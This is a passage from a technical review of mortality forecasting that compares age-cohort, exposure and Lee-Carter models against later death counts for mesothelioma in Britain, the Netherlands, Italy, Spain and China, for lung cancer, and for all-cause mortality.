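With data up to 2013, removing the period term raised the deviance by 54.6 for 44 fewer parameters (p = 0.132), so the evidence for a period effect had weakened. Because such tests detect only departures from a straight-line trend in the period effects, neither test would have detected a steady improvement in diagnosis of the kind Peto and colleagues worried about.

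Analyses also differ on whether the age-cohort model fits the data. On the counts up to 2007, its deviance was 2,441.7 with 2,496 degrees of freedom, about what a correct model would give. But when Hodgson and colleagues fitted an age-cohort model to data up to 2001, the deviance was 121.5 with 72 degrees of freedom, far more than chance would explain. Their exposure model fitted better, though not perfectly, with a deviance of 235.6 on 182 degrees of freedom.

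The way the teams grouped the data may explain much of the difference. Hodgson and colleagues pooled deaths into five-year groups, whereas Martínez Miranda and colleagues used single years of age and calendar time, and many of their cells for younger men contain at most two deaths. An overall test on such sparse data can easily miss a small departure that runs in the same direction across many cells. The good test result on single-year counts is therefore only weak evidence against the problem Hodgson and colleagues found, that later cohorts followed a flatter age pattern.

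### Why the predicted peak fell by a third

Martínez Miranda and colleagues also refitted the count-only model as if working at earlier dates. The refits include all cohorts in the data and have no intercept correction. The last column compares each peak with 2,056, the average yearly deaths among men under 90 from 2013 to 2016, when mortality was close to its highest.

| Data up to | Predicted peak | Peak year | Excess over 2,056 |
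|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 3,313 | 2021 | 61% |
| 2001 | 2,539 | 2021 | 23% |
| 2006 | 2,275 | 2020 | 11% |
| 2007 | 2,220 | 2019 | 8% |

The predicted date of the peak hardly changed, but the predicted number of deaths at the peak fell by a third. Forecasters identified the general timing of the epidemic early on but badly overestimated its size.

The men who would account for most deaths around 2020 were in their forties or younger in 1991. Few of them had died of mesothelioma by then, so the estimates of their cohort effects were based on small numbers. But random error alone would not push every forecast in the same direction. Martínez Miranda and colleagues suggest that the 1969 regulation was responsible, because its effect was not yet visible in the deaths recorded by 1991.

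The exposure model shows how this could happen. In the version that Tan and colleagues fitted, a dose of asbestos adds nothing to a man's risk for ten years. After that, its contribution grows with the time since exposure, less ten years, raised to the power 2.42. Take two men:

- **The older man** receives equal doses at ages 20, 30 and 40. At 45 his risk comes almost entirely from the first dose, because the second has barely begun to count and the third doesn't count yet. By 70 all three count heavily, and his risk is 17 times what it was at 45.
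- **The younger man** receives the same dose at 20, but regulation then protects him. At 45 his risk is only 7% lower than the older man's was at that age. By 70 it has risen less than 11-fold.

If two generations have similar death rates at 45, a forecaster using an age-cohort model assumes that both rates will rise 17-fold by age 70. The forecast for the younger generation at 70 is then nearly 60% too high. Real exposure histories were far more varied than in this example, but the calculation shows that the 1969 rules could produce an error about as large as the actual one.

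Later estimates of which cohort had the highest risk support this explanation. With data up to 1991, the highest risk appeared to be among men born between 1943 and 1948. With data up to 2001, Hodgson and colleagues placed it among men born around 1940. In HSE's 2026 figures, men born from 1935 to 1939 have among the highest rates at any given age, and rates are lower for each later cohort. Men born in the 1940s appeared to have the highest risk while they were young, but their death rates then rose more slowly than those of earlier cohorts. This may also be why the refitted models predicted the peak a few years too late. Men born in 1945 turned 75 in 2020, eight years after men born in 1937.

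Martínez Miranda and colleagues conclude that the gap between the 1995 and 2005 forecasts came mainly from new data rather than the change of method. Their refits suggest that both mattered. Ending the data in 2001 instead of 1991 lowered the age-cohort peak from 3,313 to 2,539. Switching to the preferred exposure model, also with data up to 2001, lowered it by a similar amount, to 1,846. The outcome lay between those last two figures, closer to the exposure model's.

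### The forecasts against the official counts

According to HSE, male deaths averaged 2,091 a year from 2011 to 2020 and fell to 1,771 in 2024. The 1995 forecast of 2,700 to 3,300 a year was 29% to 58% above the average for the decade in which deaths peaked.

Who is included matters for most of the other forecasts. HSE counts men of all ages, while the count-only forecasts leave out men aged 90 and over and those born after 1966. The age limit excludes more deaths than the birth-year limit. In 2013 there were 2,049 deaths among men under 90, and Martínez-Miranda and colleagues report another 74 at 90 or over.

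On this basis the 2005 forecast was too low. Its preferred version predicted 1,846 deaths among men under 90 in 2013, 10% below the actual number, though the actual number was within the 95% interval of 1,650 to 2,100. The version with clearance, which the researchers had considered slightly less good, predicted the height of the peak more accurately.

Tan and colleagues' forecast was also somewhat low. They predicted an average of 2,025 deaths a year among all men for 2012 to 2018. The actual average was 2,130, according to HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2021* (2021). The error is only 5%, but the actual average matches the average upper limit of their 90% intervals for those years, so the intervals were probably too narrow. Deaths later fell back towards the forecast. Tan and colleagues predicted 1,997 deaths for 2020 and 1,462 for 2030, which implies roughly 1,780 to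 1,860 for 2024. The provisional count for that year is just below this range.

The count-only forecasts were most accurate on the height of the peak. *Calendar Effect and In-Sample Forecasting Applied to Mesothelioma Mortality Data* (Isakson, Krummaker and colleagues, 2021) reports a highest count of 2,101 deaths among men aged 25 to 89, in 2016. The 2014 forecast had put the peak at 2,094 and the 2016 forecast at 2,079, both within about 1%. Without the intercept correction, the 2014 forecast would have peaked at about 2,190.

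The birth-cohort models forecast the decline less accurately. The next table compares the yearly death counts with three forecasts that Isakson and colleagues list. Both age-cohort forecasts use the count-only model with the 1966 cut-off. The counts for 2021 to 2024 come from recent editions of HSE's mesothelioma statistics, including *Mesothelioma Statistics for Great Britain 2024* (2024) and *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (2025). The 2020 count is an estimate from published averages for longer periods.

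| Year | Deaths, men 25–89 | Deaths, all men | Age-cohort, data to 2013 | Age-cohort, data to 2016 | HSE exposure model, data to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2,032 | – | 2,056 | – | – |
| 2015 | 2,042 | – | 2,070 | – | – |
| 2016 | 2,101 | – | 2,077 | – | – |
| 2017 | – | 2,087 | 2,079 | 2,069 | – |
| 2019 | – | 1,945 | 2,063 | 2,049 | 2,036 |
| 2020 | – | about 2,090 | 2,045 | 2,030 | 1,994 |
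| 2021 | – | 1,883 | 2,018 | 2,002 | 1,943 |
| 2022 | – | 1,856 | 1,988 | 1,969 | 1,885 |
| 2023 | – | 1,833 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | – | 1,771 | – | – | – |

Deaths in single years are noisy, as 2019 and 2020 show, so a total over several years is a safer test. About 7,790 men of all ages died of mesothelioma from 2019 to 2022. The exposure model's forecast was about 1% above that total. The age-cohort forecasts were 3% and 4% above it, even though they leave out men aged 90 and over. If 74 men in that age group died of mesothelioma each year, as in 2013, the age-cohort forecasts were 7% to 8% too high for the men they cover.

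HSE had one more year of data, and it is unclear whether its figures cover all men or only those under 90. Even if they cover only men under 90, its forecast was the closest of the three, at about 5% too high. An error in that direction would also be expected if later cohorts have a flatter age pattern than earlier ones.

The pandemic makes this less certain. Death certificates mentioned both mesothelioma and COVID-19 in 83 cases in 2020 and 72 in 2021, counting men and women together, and some of these people might otherwise have died of mesothelioma a year or two later. COVID-19 also killed older people who might have developed mesothelioma later. However, HSE found no clear excess or shortage of mesothelioma deaths during the main waves, and the decline continued through 2024. Recent counts also tend to rise as late registrations arrive. HSE first published a figure of 1,802 for 2023 and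 revised it to 1,833 a year later, so the 2024 count will probably rise to around 1,800.

The decline has at least moved from younger to older age groups, as a cohort effect should. In the 2025 edition, HSE reported that rates had been falling for some time below age 65 and were now also falling at 65 to 74. A year later it reported that rates had been falling for some time at all ages below 75 and were now also falling at 75 to 79, although the number of deaths over age 75 is still increasing. A period effect would have lowered rates at all these ages at about the same time.

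These differences matter to insurers, who pay compensation to many of the victims. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *UK Asbestos Working Party Update 2020* puts the future cost of asbestos claims to British employers' insurers between £3.5 billion and £12.1 billion for 2020 to 2060, and mesothelioma accounts for over 90% of its total estimate. The working party runs both HSE's model and the count-only age-cohort model. In the latter, it varies the age effects from 85 upwards and the cohort effects from 1965 onwards, because there are few or no data to estimate them.

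### How the age-cohort model compares with the alternatives

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues compared the count-only (age-cohort) model with HSE's exposure model, basing both on data up to 2006 and checking the forecasts against deaths up to 2013. They judged the count-only forecast slightly better. This out-of-sample test is limited because they plotted the forecasts against the deaths but gave no measure of the errors. It also covers just seven years, in which deaths were mostly still rising and the count-only forecast was the higher of the two. Once deaths began to fall faster than the count-only model implied, the exposure model became the more accurate one.

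The 2016 paper acknowledges that using the same age pattern for all cohorts is a limitation. It argues that a more flexible model would have to estimate more from very little data, and that the extra uncertainty would cancel most of the gain. Results up to 2016 support this argument, but later results suggest that letting the age pattern differ between generations had some benefit, at least when the differences were based on knowledge of exposure.

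Isakson and colleagues tested whether a period (calendar-year) effect would have helped. Their model has smooth age, cohort and period effects. The period effect can vary in earlier years but must stay constant over a recent stretch of years, and the forecast uses that same constant value. The model still allows for a steady recent trend, because it first moves any such trend into the age and cohort effects.

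They chose the length of the constant stretch by cross-validation, fitting the model without the most recent data and checking how well it predicted them. The best length was all 49 years from 1968 to 2016, which makes the model a plain age-cohort model. Shorter stretches did only slightly worse and gave similar forecasts. When they repeated the forecast using data up to 2013, different lengths gave peaks of 2,032 to 2,077 deaths between 2016 and 2018, compared with an observed peak of 2,101 in 2016. A period term would therefore have made little difference.

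None of these studies compares an age-cohort forecast of British mesothelioma deaths with an age-period forecast such as Lee-Carter. They compare age-cohort models with models that add a period term, or with exposure models, which are also built around the doses that different generations received. Isakson and colleagues mention a Lee-Carter study of mesothelioma, but it covers Argentina. The British studies therefore do not measure how much accuracy forecasters gained by using birth year instead of calendar year.

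There is still good reason to expect birth-cohort models to be much more accurate over long periods. Death rates at age 80 had been rising for decades, so a standard Lee-Carter forecast would have projected further rises. It could not have accounted for the lower asbestos exposure of the men who reached 80 later.

Male deaths rose from 1,579 in 2001 to 1,705 in 2006, the latter figure from HSE's *Projection of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain*. If they had kept growing at that rate, about 1.5% a year, there would have been some 2,250 in 2024, 27% more than the provisional count. This crude extrapolation uses total deaths, whereas a Lee-Carter forecast would treat each age separately. The extrapolation would have done well over five years, giving about 1,840 deaths for 2011, when the actual number was roughly 1,950. The age-cohort model's main advantage was that it led forecasters to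 expect a peak at all, decades before one appeared in the data.

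## Do the British results hold in other countries and for lung cancer?

In Britain, forecasters using age-cohort models roughly predicted when mesothelioma deaths would peak, but their early forecasts of the number of deaths were far too high. Dutch forecasts were also too high, while a Spanish forecast was too low. Lung cancer is a separate test because smoking, its main cause, also varied greatly between generations.

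### The Netherlands

In 2003, Dutch researchers fitted an age-cohort model to deaths from pleural mesothelioma, the form that affects the lining of the lungs, between 1969 and 1998. They forecast that male deaths would rise from 333 in 2000 to 490 in 2017 and then fall to 338 in 2028. The total for 2000 to 2028 was about 12,400, 44% less than an earlier model had predicted from data up to 1993. Adding five years of data roughly halved the predicted peak, which the earlier model had put at over 950 deaths a year between 2025 and 2030.

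There were too few deaths among men born after 1957 to estimate their risk, so the researchers assumed that men born from 1958 to 1962 had half the risk of the previous cohort and that later cohorts had none. Keeping the risk constant after 1957 would have raised the total by 20%, so the assumption of falling risk affected the total less than the new data did.

The overshoot probably had much the same cause as in Britain. The estimated cohort effects hardly changed between the two Dutch models, but the estimated death rates at older ages fell by 15% to 60%. Reid (2016), in *Review of the effectiveness of predictive models for mesothelioma*, attributes the overshoots in Britain, the Netherlands and Europe as a whole to rates rising less steeply with age in younger cohorts than in older ones. The Dutch government regulated asbestos in 1978, and industry processed about 75% less of it in the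 1980s than in the 1970s. A man born in 1945 was therefore exposed mainly in the first half of his career.

A change in record-keeping may also explain part of the drop from the old forecast to the new one. In 1996 the Netherlands adopted the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), which gave mesothelioma its own code. Adding a term to the model for the years from 1996 improved the fit far more than chance would explain, though it hardly changed the new forecast. Recorded deaths among women also fell from 43 in 1994 to 19 in 1998, much too fast for a cohort effect.

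#### What happened next

The 2003 forecast did well for men. The Netherlands registered 548 mesothelioma deaths in 2016, according to *Longkankersterfte door inhalatoire blootstelling aan asbest* (2023), a letter of advice from the Health Council of the Netherlands (Gezondheidsraad). Deaths peaked around 2017 and had fallen to about 500 a year by 2023.

These totals include women and people with mesothelioma of the abdomen. We can roughly separate these groups by dividing the 2016 deaths in the same proportions as the 12,168 diagnoses from 1993 to 2018 in *Incidence, treatment and survival of malignant pleural and peritoneal mesothelioma* (van Kooten, Belderbos and colleagues, 2022). This gives about 455 deaths among men from the pleural form, against a forecast peak of 490. The forecast left out men aged 85 and over, so the error is somewhat larger than these figures suggest. The forecast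 for women was much worse, as the same calculation gives about 65 deaths, nearly three times the number expected.

Yearly mesothelioma deaths peaked when the 2003 forecast predicted. Van Kooten and colleagues conclude that the disease peaked around 2010, ten years earlier than predicted, but they measured age-standardised rates of new cases, which adjust for changes in the population's age structure. The forecasts were of yearly deaths, which can keep rising as a population ages, even after standardised rates have begun to fall.

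The rates by age roughly follow a cohort pattern. Among men under 55, new cases fell by 6.2% a year from 1989 to 2018. At ages 65 to 79 they rose until 2006 and then fell, while over age 80 they were still rising in 2018. However, a pure cohort effect would have reached ages 55 to 64 before ages 65 to 79, and the significant decline in the younger group began only in 2009, three years after the one in the older group.

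A newer forecast may be too high. Van der Laan and Burdorf (2019), in *Asbestziektes en -sterftes in Nederland*, expected about 8,000 men to die of mesothelioma between 2019 and 2035. That averages 470 deaths a year, about the 2016 level, so deaths would have to stay near their peak for almost two decades. If men still account for about 87% of all mesothelioma deaths, male deaths had already fallen to roughly 430 a year by 2023.

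### Italy

Italy banned asbestos in 1992. In *Projecting future mortality risk of pleural mesothelioma in Italy (2020–2034)*, Sartore, Stoppa and colleagues (2026) forecast deaths from pleural mesothelioma using a Bayesian age-period-cohort model with priors that favour smooth effects. They fitted the model separately for men and women to 33,889 deaths from 1980 to 2019, in five-year age groups and five-year periods.

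The older records needed correcting because ICD-9, the classification Italy used until 2002, did not separate mesothelioma from other cancers of the pleura. The team searched the wording of death certificates from 1995 to 2002 to identify mesothelioma cases, then applied the 1995 proportion to earlier years. The correction removed 28% of the male deaths for 1995 to 1999.

| Period | Deaths, men | 90% interval | Deaths, women | 90% interval |
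|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 (recorded, corrected) | 4,732 | – | 1,778 | – |
| 2020–2024 (forecast) | 4,946 | 4,757–5,136 | 1,794 | 1,687–1,903 |
| 2025–2029 (forecast) | 4,783 | 4,528–5,039 | 1,718 | 1,563–1,873 |
| 2030–2034 (forecast) | 4,279 | 3,955–4,603 | 1,571 | 1,356–1,787 |

The Italian data show a clearer cohort pattern than the Dutch. Death rates peaked at ages 45 to 49 in 1990–1994, at 55 to 59 in 2000–2004 and at 65 to 69 in 2010–2014. All three peaks occurred in people born in the 1940s, and they came at the same times for women as for men.

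Sartore and colleagues checked their model with a score that compares the predicted range of deaths with the recorded number, and found no age group with poorly calibrated predictions. But they did not hold back any years, so the score only measures how well the model fits the data used to build it. Their death records end in 2019, so they could not compare the model's predictions with deaths since 2020.

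They do list some older forecasts, which can be compared with later deaths. Using data up to 1999, Alessandro Marinaccio and colleagues forecast between 4,250 and 5,800 male deaths for 2015–2019. The corrected count of 4,732 is within that range, but partly by accident. Marinaccio's team had corrected the older records differently and started from 3,313 deaths in 1995–1999, compared with 2,421 in the new study. They expected deaths to rise by 28% to 75% over twenty years, but in the new figures deaths nearly doubled.

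Enrico Oddone and colleagues used data up to 2014 to forecast 4,965 male deaths for 2015–2019, 5% more than the corrected count. Before correction, the count in Sartore and colleagues' table was 5,641. It was reduced even though Italy was by then using ICD-10 and the counts for 2005 to 2014 were left unchanged. If the uncorrected count is right, Oddone's forecast was 12% too low, and the new projections start from a level about 16% too low.

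### Spain and China

Birth-cohort forecasts of mesothelioma can also be too low. Reid cites a Bayesian age-period-cohort forecast for Spain that was 261 deaths, or 41%, too low.

For China, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Burden of malignant mesothelioma in China during 1990–2019*, held back the years 2015 to 2019 to compare several methods. They tested two versions of a Bayesian age-period-cohort model, which differed in how they handled random variation left over after the three effects. The main rival was Nordpred, a method that researchers at the Nordic cancer registries developed for forecasting cancer. Nordpred uses five-year age groups and periods, and its model is

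rate^(1/5) = a_x + D·t + k_t + g_c

The model uses the fifth root instead of the logarithm because a steady rise on the log scale is exponential growth on the ordinary scale, which can make long forecasts extremely high. D is the drift, the sum of the period and cohort slopes. The data do determine this sum. With the usual settings, the forecaster applies the full drift for the first five years, 75% of it for the next five, 50% for the five after that and 25% from then on.

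Huang and colleagues also tried three simple scenarios, in which rates stayed at their 2014 level, fell by 1% a year or rose by 1% a year. They ranked the methods by root mean squared error, but the error figures are only in a supplement. Among the age-period-cohort methods, the Bayesian model did best for both cases and deaths. For deaths among women, however, assuming a fall of 1% a year did better than any of these methods. The researchers attribute this to a sudden change of trend during the test period.

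This is weak evidence that the Bayesian model is better than Nordpred. The test covered only five years, too short for Nordpred's reductions in the drift to take effect. The researchers also used the same five years to choose their model, so they had no separate data to confirm the choice.

The data are also a problem because they are themselves estimates. The Global Burden of Disease project estimated Chinese mesothelioma deaths by multiplying estimated cases by an estimated ratio of deaths to cases, then applying another statistical model. The test therefore partly measures how well one model predicts the output of another.

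### Does the cause of death decide which model wins?

Di Cesare and Murphy (2009), in *Forecasting mortality, different approaches for different cause of deaths*, tested four forecasting models on three causes of death in England and Wales: lung cancer, which has a strong cohort pattern; influenza, pneumonia and bronchitis, where calendar year matters more; and motor vehicle accidents, which have no clear pattern of either kind. They fitted the models to data for 1950 to 1977 and compared the forecasts with actual death rates over the next thirty years.

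The first two models were Lee-Carter and a variant by Heather Booth, John Maindonald and Len Smith, which uses only a recent period when k_t has been close to a straight line. The third was a Bayesian model that assumes smooth changes across ages and years but has no cohort term. The fourth was an age-period-cohort model with smooth curves for all three effects.

The table gives the mean absolute error in the log death rate, averaged over ages and years. An error of 0.10 means forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.1, and an error of 0.88 means they were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4.

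| Model | Lung cancer, men | Lung cancer, women | Influenza group, men | Influenza group, women | Motor vehicle, men | Motor vehicle, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee-Carter | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Booth-Maindonald-Smith | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Bayesian, no cohort term | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Age-period-cohort | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

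For lung cancer, the age-period-cohort model was the most accurate for both sexes. Lee-Carter was the most accurate for influenza, pneumonia and bronchitis, and among men the four models ranked in exactly the reverse of their order for lung cancer. No model was clearly the most accurate for motor vehicle accidents.

The age-period-cohort model seems to have succeeded with lung cancer for different reasons in men and women. Male rates at older ages were just reaching their peak in 1977, so Lee-Carter wrongly projected that they would keep rising. The Bayesian model did almost as well as the age-period-cohort model, which suggests that men's rates could be forecast without a cohort term if the model allowed the trend to change.

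Among women, the cohort term made a very large difference. In 1977, rates were peaking among women aged 35 to 55 but still rising among older women. A forecaster using an age-period-cohort model could carry the change in the younger generations forward to older ages, much as British forecasters did with mesothelioma.

The cohort term reduced accuracy for influenza much less than it improved accuracy for lung cancer. Among men, the best and worst influenza forecasts were typically wrong by factors of 2.2 and 2.6. Much of the age-period-cohort model's error came from young ages, where it relied on poorly estimated effects for recent cohorts. From age 35 up, its error was 0.72 for men and 0.65 for women. Di Cesare and Murphy don't give the other models' errors for those ages, so it is unclear whether Lee-Carter would still have been the most accurate. The lung cancer models started at age 35,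 so they avoided the problem with young ages.

The choice of 1977 also favoured a cohort term in the lung cancer test, because a straight-line trend predicts worst when it is extended from just before a turning point. Di Cesare and Murphy warn that other fitting periods could give different results.

### Why birth year predicts lung cancer but not influenza

Smoking causes about 90% of lung cancer deaths. Most smokers start young, and the damage builds up over decades before it kills. As with asbestos, a generation's lung cancer death rate in middle age therefore helps predict its rate in old age.

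Brennan and Bray (2002), in *Recent trends and future directions for lung cancer mortality in Europe*, found in data for 20 countries that the lung cancer death rate under age 55 usually began to fall 10 to 15 years before the overall rate up to age 75. Among British men, the rate under 55 peaked around 1955 and the overall rate around 1970. Among British women, the peaks came around 1975 and 1990.

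The difference between the sexes also follows smoking history. IKNL's *Jaarplan 2025*, the annual plan of the Dutch cancer registry's parent organisation, reports that lung cancer is falling among Dutch men but rising among women, who took up smoking later. A period effect, such as a better treatment, would probably move both rates in the same direction.

An influenza epidemic, by contrast, can raise deaths in many generations during the same winter, and most of the effect is gone a year later. Forecasters can't use a generation's past death rate to predict when the next epidemic will come.

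Changes in how officials recorded deaths added more calendar-year shocks. Di Cesare and Murphy note that new rules for coding older people's deaths distorted the series between 1979 and 2000, and that the switch to ICD-10 then cut recorded respiratory deaths by 22%. Both changes fell within their test period, and no model fitted to data up to 1977 could have predicted them.

Road deaths have no long delay either. They depend mainly on current traffic, roads, cars and laws, so a seat-belt law protects people of many ages as soon as they comply.

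A cohort term is useful for both mesothelioma and lung cancer because exposure differs by birth year and leaves a lasting risk, deaths follow decades later, and few calendar-year shocks hide the pattern.

How far ahead birth year helps predict deaths depends on the delay between exposure and disease. Gezondheidsraad notes that lung cancer appears sooner after asbestos exposure than mesothelioma does. In one Dutch model, lung cancer deaths from asbestos therefore peak before 2011, at least six years before mesothelioma deaths do.

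### Smokers who quit

The main difference between smoking and asbestos is that smokers can lower their future risk by quitting. If many people in one generation quit at 50, their lung cancer rate will then rise less steeply with age than it did in earlier generations. An age-cohort forecast made before they quit will be too high, for the same reason the early mesothelioma forecasts were.

Quitting can also look like a period effect. If a tax or health campaign leads smokers of all ages to quit within a few years, lung cancer rates will start to fall at many ages at about the same time. Brennan and Bray found this pattern among Belgian and Czech men, whose rates in middle age and overall declined at almost the same time. They conclude that period effects, whether or not related to smoking, played a part there.

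Forecasters can allow for quitting if they know how smoking has changed. Reid reports that lung cancer among Finnish men closely matched earlier forecasts based on assumed changes in smoking habits. But this approach needs detailed data. Brennan and Bray could not include smoking in their model because they had no accurate figures by age, only the percentage of adults who smoked in each country in 1990 and 2000.

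## Does a cohort term improve forecasts of deaths from all causes?

Deaths from all causes include some that depend heavily on what a generation did decades earlier, like those from lung cancer, and others that hardly do, like those from influenza. In published tests, models with a cohort term have often been more accurate than the Lee-Carter model 20 or 30 years ahead, especially for men. Results one year ahead are mixed. Few of these tests compare models that differ only in the cohort term, so it is often hard to tell how much of the gain comes from it.

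### The generation born between 1925 and 1945

In 2004 the actuary Richard Willets compared how fast death rates had been falling at different ages in England and Wales. According to Lam and Wang, he found that rates had fallen exceptionally fast among men and women born between 1925 and 1945, who became known as the "golden generations". The demographer Michael Murphy used the term for people born in the early 1930s.

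*Cohort effects in mortality modelling* (Fung, Peters and Shevchenko, 2017) lists the explanations that Murphy discussed. Smoking habits changed between generations. Diet and living conditions improved during and after the Second World War. Few babies were born in those years, so this generation faced less competition for resources as it aged. It also benefited from medical advances, although these would count as a cohort effect only if they helped this generation more than those before and after it.

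Mortality can improve rapidly without being low. Suppose period effects lower all death rates by 1.5% a year, and each birth year from 1925 to 1945 has a risk 1.5% lower than the one before. Mortality at age 70 then falls by about 3% a year from 1995 to 2015, as these cohorts reach 70, and by 1.5% a year before and after. The data show these changes of pace, but not how much of the 3% comes from period effects and how much from cohort effects.

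In this example, the fast improvement at age 55 ended in 2000, and at age 80 it began only in 2005. A Lee-Carter forecast made in 2005 would therefore have overestimated improvement at 55 and underestimated it at 80.

The golden generations were reaching retirement just as actuaries were building new models for pensions and annuities. In 2009, three years after Renshaw and Haberman's extension of Lee-Carter, Andrew Cairns and colleagues added a cohort term to the Cairns-Blake-Dowd model, which they had designed for older ages:

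log(q / (1 − q)) = k1_t + k2_t·(x − X) + g_c

Here q is the probability of dying within a year and X is the average age in the data. Without the cohort term g_c, the log odds of death form a straight line across ages, whose height and slope change each year. The cohort term lets the log odds for particular generations lie above or below that line. Plat's model, also from 2009, combines a cohort term with several period effects that vary by age.

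### A better fit does not prove a cohort pattern

Fung and colleagues fitted the Lee-Carter model with and without a cohort term to death rates at ages 65 to 95 in England and Wales, Italy and the United States from 1970 to 2010. They used a Bayesian state-space model, which estimates the period and cohort effects at the same time as the time-series processes used to project them. The forecasts therefore include uncertainty that the usual method leaves out by estimating the effects first and the processes afterwards.

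Without a cohort term, the errors for England and Wales and for Italy formed a clear diagonal band for people born around 1920. Adding the term removed the band. In the American data, the band was barely visible even without the term. Patterns were similar for men and women in all three countries. Lam and Wang cite another comparison, based on smoothed graphs for five countries, that found stronger cohort effects in Japan and the United Kingdom than in the Netherlands, Spain and the United States.

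Fung and colleagues measured overall fit with the deviance information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity; lower values are better. Among men, adding a simple cohort term lowered the criterion by 958 in England and Wales, 1,675 in Italy and 1,261 in the United States. By this measure, the fit improved more in the United States, where the team could see almost no cohort pattern, than in England and Wales, where the pattern was strong.

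A likely reason is that Lee-Carter has only one period effect. If American mortality followed a more complicated path over time, the many cohort parameters could capture some of what that single effect missed. Fung and colleagues leave open whether a second period effect would have worked as well. They also found that the American estimates changed substantially when they let the strength of the cohort effect vary with age, which also suggests that the term was not measuring a stable trait of each generation.

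The study's forecasts with and without the cohort term differed substantially for England and Wales and for Italy, but much less for the United States. No years of data were held back to test the forecasts against, so we cannot tell from this study which were better.

### Nineteen held-back years in England and Wales

Wong and Valdez's study of men in England and Wales is the cleanest test because it compared Lee-Carter with and without a cohort term and changed nothing else. They fitted the models to data for ages 0 to 99 from 1961–2002 and scored their forecasts for 2003–2021.

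They repeated the comparison with three distributions for the number of deaths. The Poisson distribution sets the variance equal to the mean, which is too low for real death counts. The negative binomial allows a larger variance, and the Conway-Maxwell-Poisson distribution allows a larger or smaller one. The next table shows two scores, and lower is better for both.

| Distribution of deaths | Average distance (CRPS), no cohort term | Average distance (CRPS), cohort term | Log score, no cohort term | Log score, cohort term |
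|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 235.6 | 154.0 | 10.82 | 15.57 |
| Negative binomial | 255.0 | 153.3 | 9.05 | 13.86 |
| Conway-Maxwell-Poisson | 227.6 | 151.9 | 7.20 | 8.95 |

The cohort term reduced the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) by 33% to 40%. The CRPS measures how far the forecast distribution lies from the actual number of deaths. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error.

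The log score became worse with all three distributions. It depends on the probability the forecaster gave to the observed number of deaths, and it heavily penalises forecasts in which that probability was close to zero. With the Conway-Maxwell-Poisson distribution, the rise from 7.20 to 8.95 means that this probability was typically almost six times lower with the cohort term than without it.

Both results can be true because the scores weight errors differently. The CRPS is measured in deaths, so it depends mostly on older ages, where most men die. The log score gives more weight to cells with few deaths. The cohort term may therefore have helped at older ages while making the forecasts too confident elsewhere, such as among children born after 2002, whose cohort effects the model had to extrapolate. The test also includes 2020 and 2021, when COVID-19 raised mortality, and a model with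 narrow prediction intervals scores worse when it misses such years.

The intervals became narrower because the cohort term accounts for differences between generations that the model otherwise treats as random noise. Wong and Valdez estimated the variance of the death counts at 4.2 times the mean without the term and 1.7 times with it. They report that the narrower intervals still covered the held-back death rates well, except under the Poisson distribution, where the intervals were too narrow. They base this claim on graphs for selected ages, and the worse log scores are a reason to be cautious about it.

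### One year ahead and thirty years ahead

Shang and Haberman (2020), in *Retiree mortality forecasting*, compared models at ages 60 and over in 19 countries. The data began in 1950 and ended between 2011 and 2016, depending on the country. They held back the last 30 years to test the forecasts. After each forecast they added one more year of data and fitted the models again, so for each country and sex they had 30 forecasts one year ahead but only one 30 years ahead.

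They also fitted every model twice, once to ages 60 and over and once to all ages, but scored only the forecasts for ages 60 and over. The table shows the average percentage error in the death rates across the 19 countries. The first two models have no cohort term. The two-component version of Lee-Carter adds a second period effect, which can act on different ages from the first. It also assumes normally distributed errors instead of Poisson ones, so the two Lee-Carter columns differ in more than the second component.

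| Horizon and sex | Ages fitted | Lee-Carter (Poisson) | Lee-Carter, two components | Age-period-cohort | Plat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year, women | 60+ | 5.1 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| 1 year, women | All | 5.2 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| 1 year, men | 60+ | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 year, men | All | 6.6 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| 30 years, women | 60+ | 19.4 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 27.7 |
| 30 years, women | All | 19.4 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 30.6 |
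| 30 years, men | 60+ | 51.4 | 59.0 | 48.4 | 52.8 |
| 30 years, men | All | 54.3 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 64.2 |

One year ahead, the plain age-period-cohort model was less accurate than Lee-Carter for both sexes. The cohort term isn't necessarily the cause, because the plain model also lacks Lee-Carter's b_x, so its period effect changes the log death rate by the same amount at every age. Plat's model, which has a cohort term and lets period effects vary by age, was the most accurate one year ahead.

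Plat's model lost its advantage in forecasts thirty years ahead. Lee-Carter was the most accurate for women, and the age-period-cohort model was the most accurate for men, by a wide margin when fitted to all ages. For each sex, the same model also had the best prediction-interval score, which rewards narrow intervals that contain the outcome.

The result for women depends on Japan, where the all-age age-period-cohort forecast had an error of 52.5%, compared with 22.8% for Lee-Carter. Without Japan, the average errors for the other 18 countries fall to 18.1% for the age-period-cohort model and 19.2% for Lee-Carter, so the age-period-cohort model becomes the more accurate of the two. These results therefore don't show that either model was clearly better for women.

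*A Practitioner-Oriented Evaluation of Mortality Forecasting Methods* (Grossman and Wilson, 2025) reports a longer set of tests, using Australian data for ages 0 to 105 starting in 1921. The forecasts run for 30 years from jump-off years of 1950, 1960, 1970, 1980 and 1990. The next table shows the average absolute error in life expectancy at 65, in years. The Lee-Carter figures are for the version fitted with the same software as the age-period-cohort model.

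| Horizon | Lee-Carter, men | Age-period-cohort, men | Lee-Carter, women | Age-period-cohort, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 10 years | 1.23 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 20 years | 2.37 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 0.73 |
| 30 years | 3.84 | 1.45 | 2.53 | 1.19 |

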